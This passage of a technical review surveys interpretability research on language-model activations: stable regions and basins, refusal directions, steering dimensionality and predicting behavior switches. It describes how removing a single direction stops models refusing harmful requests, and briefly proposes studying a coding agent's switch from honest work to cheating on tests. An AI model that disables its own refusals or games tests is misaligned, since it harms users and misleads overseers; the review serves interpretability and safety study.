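where π(a | o) is the probability of the move a given the observation o, G is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline that reduces noise. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the activation, so it points toward activations that make the move more likely. The two moves at the fork have different gradients even though they start from the same activation. Adding the vector raised the share of upper routes from 43% to 82%, close to the 86% that the researchers got by retraining the weights. Even one example of each route was enough to build a vector that worked this well.

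Steering moved the agent past the point where the two routes are equally likely, so there is a boundary along the vector's direction. But the unsteered agent never crosses this boundary. It goes up on some runs and down on others only because of random sampling.

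## Stable regions in the activations of language models

A small change to a language model's activation often leaves the output almost unchanged, while a slightly larger one changes it abruptly. Researchers study this by moving one activation toward another in small steps and recording the output at each step. This method doesn't require choosing a behavior first, so it can reveal boundaries that researchers weren't looking for.

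Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt after the first layer, which gave them two activations, A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replaced A with a blend of the two, and measured how far the final activation moved:

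d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

Here F stands for the remaining layers, and α goes from 0, the original activation, to 1, the activation from the other prompt.

In Qwen2-0.5B, d hardly rose at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The model's predictions shifted in a similar way from "quiet", the top prediction for the first prompt, to "a", the top prediction for the second. For two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", d rose in almost a straight line. Janiak and colleagues scaled every curve to end at the same height, so a straight line shows that the change was even, but not how large it was. They infer that the activations for the first two prompts lie in different stable regions and that those for the "mist" and "dust" sentences share one. A stable region is a part of activation space where small changes barely affect the output, surrounded by a boundary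 where they affect it a lot.

### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had already described the flat stretches in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, calling them activation plateaus. They rotated activations in GPT-2 Small through increasing angles while keeping their length fixed. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence barely changed until about 40° when they rotated activations from real text, but it rose immediately when they rotated random points with the same mean and covariance.

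Their report also claimed that a plateau is shorter in the direction of another real activation than in a random direction. This suggested that sensitivity could help researchers find the directions a network uses. Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in this result, because of a flaw described in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024). The report's experiments used the target activation minus the original one as the direction, so each step also removed some of the original. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, which leaves the original in place. Over about 2 million tokens, real and random activations then gave nearly the same results. The researchers still saw plateaus, so the correction doesn't affect the basic finding.

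Artificial activations that match the statistics of real ones don't seem to produce full plateaus. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They chose directions that were about as common as those in a real activation and had similar angles to its strongest direction. The plateaus around these artificial activations were still weaker than those around real ones. Heimersheim and Mendel also acknowledge a more mundane explanation, that GPT-2 may behave oddly when its activations are unlike any it normally produces.

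### How the boundaries sharpen

Janiak and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books. In randomly initialized models, d rose almost in a straight line. During training, a jump appeared and became steeper. It was also steeper in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers also colored flat slices of activation space by the model's output. During training, a smooth gradient turned into solid patches with sharp borders, and some patches appeared to split. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

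The sharpening also happens from layer to layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced it through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the jump between them steeper. The sharpness depended mainly on the number of layers between where they changed the activation and where they measured the effect.

Many layers of mild squeezing are enough to produce an abrupt jump. Suppose t is a position between A and B, with 0 at A and 1 at B, and each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³. This moves t slightly toward the nearer end, so 0.4 becomes 0.35, then 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10. Near the midpoint, each layer stretches small distances by a factor of about 1.5, so ten layers stretch them by about 1.5¹⁰, or 58. Distances grow similarly when an agent feeds its own state back to itself, but over time steps instead of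 layers.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also found which part of the network produces the plateaus. Besides attention heads, a transformer layer contains a feedforward block, which processes each token's residual stream separately. When the researchers fixed the output of every feedforward block at its average over the whole path from A to B, the plateaus disappeared. Fixing the attention outputs in the same way had little effect.

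Stable regions are much larger than the linear pieces of a network, also called polytopes. In a network whose neurons switch on above a threshold, the computation is exactly linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so each piece ends where a neuron switches. In Qwen2-0.5B, a path between two prompts typically crosses one stable-region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer change sign. Janiak and colleagues compared only the two ends of each path, so they did not count gates that switched and then switched back.

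The two kinds of boundary may still be related. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that neurons switched on or off more often per unit of distance at the edge of a plateau than elsewhere. (GPT-2's neurons switch on smoothly, so the researchers counted a neuron as on when its output was above zero.) Many small creases therefore seem to lie close together at the edge of a plateau.

Many of these regions may correspond to different tokens rather than different modes of behavior. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs of excerpts with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, even when they had nothing else in common, while the pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. After a single layer, an activation probably still contains mostly information about the token itself. But the jumps persisted, though smoother, when Janiak and colleagues changed activations after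 the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where activations contain more information about the context.

### The error-correction hypothesis

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory about superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, and that many directions can't all be at right angles. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, for example, a feature with strength 10 along one also produces a false reading of 1 along the other. A network that computes with such readings needs to suppress the small false ones, or the errors could grow from layer to layer.

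If the network responds to a feature only above a certain level, that would explain a plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel roughly estimate that about 100 of 20,000 features are active at once. A random push adds a little to many features, and each addition stays below that level. A push along a single feature's direction should reach it sooner.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't need superposition, is that predicting text well requires similar outputs in similar contexts, so training should make a model insensitive to small variations around its usual activations. This explains why a plateau is useful, but not how the layers create one.

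Some evidence suggests that later layers actively suppress a push. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, a 2025 study of injected vectors, the residual stream became more like its undisturbed version over the layers after an injection, and the component along the injected direction decayed roughly exponentially. Later layers could make the disturbance relatively smaller just by adding unrelated material, but that would not shrink this component.

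In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found another form of correction, in which neighboring layers partly undo each other's contributions. It appeared in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two contributions. They did not find it in GPT-2, which does have plateaus, so it is probably a separate effect.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether networks treat feature directions differently from mixtures of them. They rotated an activation h by an angle θ while keeping its length fixed:

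h(θ) = h cos θ + ‖h‖ d sin θ,

where d is a direction of length one at right angles to h. The breaking angle is the smallest θ at which the effect on a late layer exceeds a set threshold. They measured it for two directions separately, which gave θ₁ and θ₂, and then for mixtures of the form d₁ cos φ + d₂ sin φ. Finally, they found the exponent p that best fit

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1.

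If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters, with each direction measured in units of its own breaking point, so an even mixture breaks the plateau as easily as either direction alone. If p is greater than 2, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. As p grows without limit, this factor approaches 1.41 and the thresholds for the two directions become independent. If a single flat boundary cut across both directions, pushes along them would add up, giving p = 1, and an even mixture would need a push only 0.71 times as large.

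The table gives the average exponents for Gemma 2 9B, along with the extra push that each exponent implies for an even mixture:

| Type of direction | Average p (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept, such as gender | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4% |
| Direction optimized for a large effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
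| Difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 1% |
| Principal component | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 1% |

The first three types are candidates for real features, and the others are controls. The concept directions also gave average exponents above 2 in five other models and with different layers, thresholds and measures of the effect. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions toward random ones, the exponent p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

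The effect is consistent but small, possibly because the candidate directions only approximate the true ones. In a toy network with known features, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. However, in preliminary work, searching for directions with a high p turned up some that did not behave like features. Plateaus could also reflect general robustness, or a tendency to return activations to a lower-dimensional surface where they normally lie. The breaking angle does not depend on a flat start, so an exponent above 2 shows that a network favors certain directions, whatever causes the plateaus.

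### Measuring basins by how much the layers stretch them

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the areas between activations in more detail. They moved an activation x around a circle centered at the origin:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖(u sin θ + x̂ cos θ),

where x̂ is x scaled to length one and u is a direction of length one at right angles to it. At 0° the point is the original activation, at 90° nothing of the original is left, and at 180° the point is its exact opposite. The length never changes. In early trials with straight lines, very long activations swamped whatever the layers added to them, so the researchers chose circles.

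They then passed every point on the circle through a block of layers f, which gave a closed curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)), and calculated its speed:

speed = ‖dη/dθ‖.

Speed measures how far apart the layers spread neighboring points. If one degree of rotation moves the output by 0.2 in one place and by 2 in another, the layers have spread the points in the second place ten times as far apart. A region of low speed between two peaks is a basin, and the peak between two basins is a barrier. With two directions instead of one, the circle becomes a sphere, and the equivalent of speed is how much the layers stretch each small patch of its surface.

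Activations from real text lay in low-speed basins in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Finlayson and colleagues compared these activations with synthetic ones. They drew some from a normal distribution with the real activations' mean and covariance, and made others by shuffling each coordinate among real activations. The speed at a single activation did not distinguish real from synthetic. But on circles through two activations, a barrier usually separated the real ones, while the synthetic ones generally shared a basin.

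The researchers tested this on 128 new pairs of real activations. Barrier height separated real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation. This is strong evidence that the layers respond differently to real and synthetic activations, but the test did not measure how well a barrier predicts a change in behavior.

Low speed measures only how closely the layers pack points compared with neighboring areas, so it also doesn't prove that the layers pull points toward a common state. Changes in the activations' length provide some evidence of a pull. Real activations usually grow moderately longer as they pass through a layer, while synthetic ones often shrink. After more layers, the synthetic activations' growth approached that of real ones, as if the network were moving them toward the regions that real activations occupy.

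### Basins for refusal and for languages

To connect basins with behavior, Finlayson and colleagues computed a refusal direction for Llama 3 8B Instruct as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then mapped expansion around each token of the model's replies to "Why is the sky blue?" and "How do I poison someone?"

When the model answered the harmless question, its activations lay in one basin, and many tokens had a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. When it refused the harmful request, its activations lay in a deep basin on the refusal side, and there was a shallow basin on the other side. The researchers then repeated the harmless question but moved the activation at the first token of the reply into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later tokens also tended to lie on the refusal side, although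 the researchers had steered only the first token.

The activations may have stayed there because the reply already contained the beginning of a refusal, which the model would probably have continued even if the basins had no effect. Inserting the same opening words as text, without steering, would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment still shows that a push at a single token can change the mode of a whole short reply, though the push was stronger than researchers normally use when they steer every token.

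Finlayson and colleagues compared three language modes: English, Chinese and Greek. They averaged activations from Wikipedia articles in each language at layer 16 of Llama, and used the differences between the averages as directions. On a sphere spanned by the English–Chinese and English–Greek directions, they found three basins, and the activations they plotted from each language fell into that language's basin. Two directions were enough to tell the three modes apart by eye. The basin for English, the main language of the training data, was by far the largest.

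These boundaries also matched a change in output. When the researchers moved activations along the English–Chinese direction, the model produced English tokens in the first basin and Chinese tokens in the second. For this test, they removed the preceding text and kept only a marker that opens the sequence.

### Steering into the middle of a basin

If steering works by moving an activation into another basin, the best steering strength should vary from token to token, since a fixed strength will sometimes undershoot the basin and sometimes overshoot it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each token, their adaptive method calculates the speed along the steering direction, finds the basin that contains the activation, and moves the activation to the lowest point of another basin on the Chinese side. If the only other basin is on the English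 side, the activation is probably Chinese already, and the method does not change it. If the method finds no other basin, which happened less than 0.5% of the time, it uses a fixed strength.

They compared this with the plain difference between the language averages and with a version whose strength they had tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. They also calculated an upper limit by choosing the best strength for every token after seeing the results. Each test used 10,000 tokens. The table shows how often the model's top-ranked next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese, leaving out tokens such as punctuation that could belong to either:

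| Steering strength | Chinese (Wikipedia) | Not Chinese (Wikipedia) | Chinese (other web text) | Not Chinese (other web text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Adaptive steering beat tuned steering on every measure. On Wikipedia text, its share of Chinese tokens was only 1.0 percentage point higher, which is 9% of the gap between tuned steering and the upper limit. On other web text, the gain was 3.1 points, or 41% of the gap. The gain was probably larger there because the researchers had tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia, while the adaptive method recalculates the strength for each activation. The 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens that the study highlights is relative, from 8.2% to 6.6%.

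The result supports the idea that basins matter for control, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The adaptive method chooses a separate strength for each token and leaves some tokens unsteered, and either could help for reasons unrelated to basins. A fairer comparison would use another rule that adjusts the strength for each token without using speed.

### From one token to an agent's behavior

Most of these experiments measure a single pass through the layers. Because each token has its own residual stream, a language model doesn't automatically stay in the same basin when it moves on to the next token. A mode can persist across tokens only through the text the model has written and the attention heads that read earlier tokens. Experiments that remove the context block both routes, so they provide little evidence about how long a mode would last.

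*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, a 2026 study of false answers, comes closer to testing a whole reply. It replaced the activation at one early step of a false answer with the activation from a correct answer to the same prompt. This corrected the reply in 33% of 24 trials, compared with 12.5% of 48 trials when the replacement came from a different prompt. The samples are small, and the 95% intervals (18–53% and 6–25%) overlap. At the best layer for each direction, an activation from a false answer spoiled a correct answer 2.6 times as often as an activation from a correct answer repaired a false one. Some replacements produced a reply that was neither correct nor the original false answer, so a reply can leave one basin without reaching the intended one.

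None of these studies follows an agent through many turns of a task, so we can only infer that the same boundaries govern a switch such as the one from honest work to cheating. Researchers could test this directly by recording a coding agent's activations at the same token in its last honest turn and its first cheating turn, for example at the end of a test report. They could then look for a barrier between the two activations while leaving the full transcript in place. They would also need to compare pairs of honest turns, because there is often a barrier between two activations taken from ordinary text, even when no behavior has switched.

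## How many directions separate one response mode from another

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. They used "mediated" to mean that adding the direction to the residual stream made a model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing requests it would normally refuse.

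One direction was enough to control the refusals tested, but this leaves open whether other directions would also work and how many quantities determine whether the network refuses. Later work has revised the claim on both points.

### What a working direction shows

Suppose an activation has two numbers, both normally near 0, and the model refuses when their sum exceeds 1. The boundary is a straight line, and an activation's position along the diagonal perpendicular to it determines whether the model refuses. But raising either number alone past 1 also causes a refusal. Two directions at right angles can therefore each trigger a refusal, even though position along a single direction determines the outcome.

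Now suppose a second network refuses when either number exceeds 1. The same two pushes still cause a refusal, but this boundary has a corner, so no single direction describes it. The activation (1.2, −1) produces a refusal and (0.6, 0.6) does not, even though (0.6, 0.6) has the larger sum. Pushing along one number at a time can't distinguish the two networks, but raising both numbers from 0 to 0.6 can, because it causes a refusal only in the first.

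Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole families of working directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are at right angles to each other and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. (Negative amounts could cancel the effect.) Every direction in the cone has to make refusal steadily more likely as the push along it grows. Removing it has to suppress refusals while leaving replies to harmless requests alone.

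Meeting the first requirement is weak evidence of several mechanisms, because the network that adds its two numbers also has a cone of this kind. The second requirement is harder to meet with one flat boundary. If five orthogonal directions contributed equally to such a boundary, each would have a cosine of only 0.45 with the boundary's normal, and removing one would leave 80% of a displacement along that normal. The model should then still refuse in most cases.

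Two directions at right angles can still interact, since later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for representationally independent directions, where intervening on either leaves the other unaffected. They found several that control refusal, which is better evidence of separate mechanisms than the cones alone.

### Counting the directions needed for control

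The counting rule that Wang and colleagues proposed in October 2026 defines a behavior's steering dimensionality. If S(k) is the share of responses that stay coherent and change as intended when researchers steer with k directions, the steering dimensionality is the number t for which

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) when k ≥ t.

The rule covers both inducing and suppressing the behavior, which can take different numbers of directions. In the network that refuses when either number exceeds 1, one direction is enough to cause refusals, but preventing all of them takes two.

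Researchers tested 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions, extracted with three methods, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough. Adding it made the models refuse harmless queries nearly as often as adding five did. All three methods gave a direction that worked in Qwen, and two of the three did in Llama.

A steering dimensionality of 1 doesn't mean that the mechanism has one dimension. Suppose an early layer sets one number when it detects a harmful request, and a later layer uses that number to set a second, which triggers the refusal. Raising either number causes a refusal, and holding either at zero prevents it. Each direction passes both tests, but the mechanism has two parts, and an unusual input could set the second number without the first.

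Even five directions were not enough to control refusals when Llama and Qwen were instructed to refuse everything. In Llama, control mostly leveled off after three directions with one of the extraction methods, but suppressing refusals failed in all four test settings. In Qwen, suppression had some effect but made many responses incoherent. Directions taken from safety refusals barely affected refusals under this instruction.

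The comparison between the two kinds of refusal is not quite fair because Wang and colleagues took their directions from different points. The safety directions came from activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before any reply. The directions for the other kind came from the end of complete replies, some refusing and some helpful, so they may describe a finished refusal rather than what leads to one. Whole-run averages in the two-route grid have the same problem. A different set of five directions might also work where these five failed.

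### Refusals of different kinds

Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of declined requests, including harmful requests, questions with missing information, requests for things a model can't do, and questions that treat it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories clustered together, separately from those for missing information and inability.

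Some of that overlap may come from how they computed the directions. For most categories, they subtracted the same benign average from each refusal average. If the benign average and two refusal averages are equally far apart, the three form an equilateral triangle. The two directions then meet at 60°, which gives a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing particular in common.

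Steering gives better evidence that the directions share something. Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions while the models answered 100 benign prompts, chosen so that each model normally refused half of them. Gemma refused 93–100% of the prompts, depending on the direction, and Llama 3 8B refused 70–100%. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ten directions raised the refusal rate to at least 90%, but the one for incomplete requests left it at 47%.

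The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral objections or professional disclaimers. The features learned by a sparse autoencoder may explain this. A small core of them was active across the 11 categories, and a larger number were specific to one or a few. Each direction would then change the core features, which affect whether the model refuses, and some of the specific features, which affect how it refuses.

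At the reported strengths, though, the models refused nearly everything, so differences between directions were hard to detect. At lower strengths, the directions for missing information and inability raised refusals somewhat more gradually. The core also doesn't account for every refusal, since models without the safety direction still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests in the non-safety categories.

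García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, report that signals for refusing politically sensitive topics are concentrated in deeper layers and spread across many dimensions. That spread is compatible with a single direction, because one direction can have a component in every coordinate.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided the problem of a shared benign average. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. In each set, one prompt asked about something the model couldn't know, such as a made-up person, another was unsafe to answer, and the other two were answerable versions of these. Subtracting the activations for each answerable version from those for its counterpart gave one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. At the layer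 where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. If we split each direction into a shared part and a specific part at right angles to it, the shared part accounts for 85–90% of the squared length.

A probe trained on the safety prompts and their twins also classified the knowledge prompts with 80–86% accuracy. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts classified the safety prompts with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The cosine can't explain this asymmetry, since it is the same both ways. Son and colleagues suggest that the knowledge probe relies more on features specific to knowledge. A badly placed threshold could also explain part of the gap, because accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the direction.

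The component specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most layers and separated the two kinds of refusal only in the last few. Son and colleagues describe this as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the network first commits to refusing and then selects the reason. At the last layer, the shared direction favored words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words such as "legal" and "privacy" from words about what is currently available.

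Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B. Their directions for missing knowledge and safety had a cosine of 0.19, and a third direction, for ambiguous questions, had cosines of 0.16 and 0.09 with those two. Random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the overlap is small but probably real. Steering along each direction could make the model decline to answer more often. For example, adding the ambiguity direction turned a confident wrong answer about a Pledge of Allegiance bill into a request to specify which bill. The ambiguity direction also affected questions about missing knowledge but not harmful requests, while each of the other two directions affected all three kinds of prompt.

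The two studies used different models and chose their prompts differently. Son and colleagues kept only refusal prompts that all six models refused. Itai and colleagues sorted theirs by whether a model should decline, so their knowledge direction may partly represent the difference between real and fictional names. They also compared directions from slightly different layers. Because the cosine between two refusal directions depends so much on the prompts and layers, we can't use it to determine how many mechanisms there are.

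### When the written reasoning carries the decision

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it replies, so it can also carry a decision forward in that text. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four such models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they sampled five reasoning texts and then five replies from each text, and scored the replies from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If one text always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5 across both texts but 0 within each.

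Holding the reasoning text fixed substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the reasoning text almost completely determined whether the model refused. But the text might only record a decision the model made before it started writing.

To find out when the outcome was settled, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model continue from there. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different reasoning texts led to different outcomes. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, this happened more gradually.

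Opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes in the Llama model. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model trained on outputs from the same teacher. The two models have different activation spaces, so the effect must have transferred between them through the words.

The refusals and the compliant replies follow the same prompt, so no boundary in the activations at its last token can separate them. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied one 8-billion-parameter model and likewise concluded that activations and written reasoning jointly encode refusal. Counting directions at one token therefore misses part of what determines the reply.

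### Asking for clarification instead of answering

Jalal-Kamali found that Llama 3.3 70B asked the user for clarification instead of doing the task on 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted this behavior with 87% accuracy. As a baseline, the same kind of probe reached 72% on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The smaller model had not written the replies, so its probe could only pick up how ambiguous the prompts were. The larger model may also represent the prompts in more detail, so its upcoming decision may not explain the whole gap of about 15 points.

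Jalal-Kamali then added the direction at layer 40, the middle of the network, with seven strengths on 50 prompts:

| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that ask for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The rate of the behavior was 0% under the strongest push away from it, 40% with no steering, and 86% under the strongest push toward it. That last push was very large, about as long as a typical activation at that layer.

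The direction controls the behavior, but the table shows no sign of an abrupt switch. A sharp boundary near the model's normal activations should make the log-odds curve steep between 0 and +6, but the curve is flattest there. Each prompt could still have its own sharp threshold, which averaging across prompts would hide.

Ablating the direction reduced the number of replies that asked for clarification from 21 of 50 to 9. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the prompts used for fitting and testing, the number fell from 23 of 50 to 5. Ablating random directions left 19 and 23 such replies, respectively. The direction therefore accounts for most of the behavior, and something else sustains the rest. Another fitting method separated the test prompts about equally well, but its two directions, one from each half of the prompts, had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the difference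 of means. As in other models, quite different directions could be used to detect the same behavior.

### Five traits and one axis of behavior

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, looked for separate directions for five traits in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user. In 50 simulated tasks, the agent could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. All five steering vectors had largely the same effect of making the agent ask the user less often. Yap calls this a single agency axis.

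The five vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, with a largest cosine of 0.086, so the axis in the behavior does not correspond to a single direction in the activations. Most of the vectors came from different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret, but the two from the same layer were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.065.

One axis may be too simple even as a description of behavior, because the measures overlap. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the agent never asked the user anything and as deferential if it did, so one score always rises when the other falls. An agent that does nothing also counts as autonomous. The vectors for persistence and risk raised the autonomy score most, by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 for the autonomy vector. But these two vectors mostly stopped the agent from asking questions without getting it to do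 anything else. The number of other tool calls, which Yap counted separately, rose significantly with only three of the five vectors.

Those three also differed in what the agent did instead of asking. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user and none ran code. With the autonomy vector, 48% ran code and 44% were web searches. With the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. As with the refusal directions, vectors that had a similar effect on whether the agent acted had different effects on how it acted.

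## Predicting when a language model's output will switch

Knowing which direction controls a behavior is not enough to predict when a model will switch by itself. Researchers have tried to predict these switches, some further ahead than others. One predictive model calculates how many examples a prompt must contain before a language model changes its usual answer. A formula from a group of physicists predicts whether and how soon a response will turn from acceptable to unacceptable content. A direction in a model's activations signals a change of topic shortly before it happens.

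### How many examples it takes to change an answer

Language models can pick up a new behavior from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The first few examples often have little effect, and then a few more change most of the answers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues explain this pattern with Bayes' rule in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026). In one of their tasks, a model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt swap the meanings of these labels. The model can follow the examples or keep to the usual meanings.

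Let c stand for the swapped meanings and c′ for the usual ones. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | examples) / p(c′ | examples) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(examples | c) / p(examples | c′)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds of the new behavior are the prior log-odds plus the evidence from the examples. Language models gain less from each additional example. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. N examples together then provide roughly γN^(1−α), where γ is the strength of the evidence. With α = 0.5, for instance, four times as many examples provide twice as much evidence.

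Steering enters through a further assumption, that the log-odds depend on a weighted sum of the activation. Adding m times a steering vector then raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, am, whatever the prompt contains. This has the same effect as changing the prior odds. The full model is

log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α),

where b is the prior log-odds. The behavior reaches 50% when the log-odds are zero, which happens at

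N* = [−(b + am) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

For example, let the prior log-odds be −6 and the evidence equal the square root of N. Without steering, the switch comes when √N = 6, or after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the evidence needed to 4, so 16 examples are enough:

| Number of examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without steering | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
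| Probability with steering worth +2 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Steering adds less than 2 percentage points when the prompt contains no examples, but the same amount of steering adds 38 points when it contains 16 or 36. A modest intervention can therefore seem harmless with a short prompt and change most answers with a longer one.

N* gives the location of the switch but not its sharpness. In this illustration, the unsteered probability rises from 10% at about 14 examples to 90% at about 67. If the prior log-odds were −12 and each example provided twice as much evidence, N* would still be 36, but the same rise would occur between about 24 and 50 examples.

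### How well the model of examples and steering predicts

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of questions about personality traits and attitudes. Each yes-or-no question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. Every example in the prompt gave the answer that matched the trait. That answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model could not match the trait just by agreeing with everything.

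The researchers tested 25 numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, at 29 steering strengths. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random sets of examples. They fitted a, b, γ and α to the results from most of the steering strengths and predicted the results for the rest. The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five sets, and the predicted and actual values of N* had a correlation of 0.97.

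The model also worked outside these five sets. The held-out correlation was 0.96 for the swapped sentiment labels, so the approach can extend to three possible answers. It was 0.87 for more benign traits, such as an interest in science or music, which Llama already tended to express. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answers after only a few examples, and its correlation was again 0.98.

These predictions are good but limited. The held-out steering strengths mostly lay between strengths used in the fit, and the fit had covered every number of examples. Many of the probabilities were close to 100%, where almost any S-shaped curve would be accurate. The result for N* is more informative because it concerns the part of the curve where the probability changes. But each N* describes an average over many prompts, and the output for an individual prompt could switch much earlier or later.

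The predictions failed when steering was very strong. Llama's answers then approached 50% yes and 50% no, even after many examples, so the log-odds no longer rose in a straight line. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such models may represent the behavior nonlinearly, or that their method may have produced a poor steering vector.

The boundary in this study is a curve in a plane of two experimental settings, the number of examples and the steering strength. It would correspond to a flat activation boundary if the log-odds depended on one weighted sum. Even then, examples and steering could move the activation in different directions, as long as both raised that sum. An exploratory result makes this plausible, because a steering vector computed from prompts that already contained examples differed in direction from the original and had a weaker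 effect at equal length. The researchers did not report whether the activation approaches a fixed threshold along either vector as examples accumulate.

### A competition between dot products

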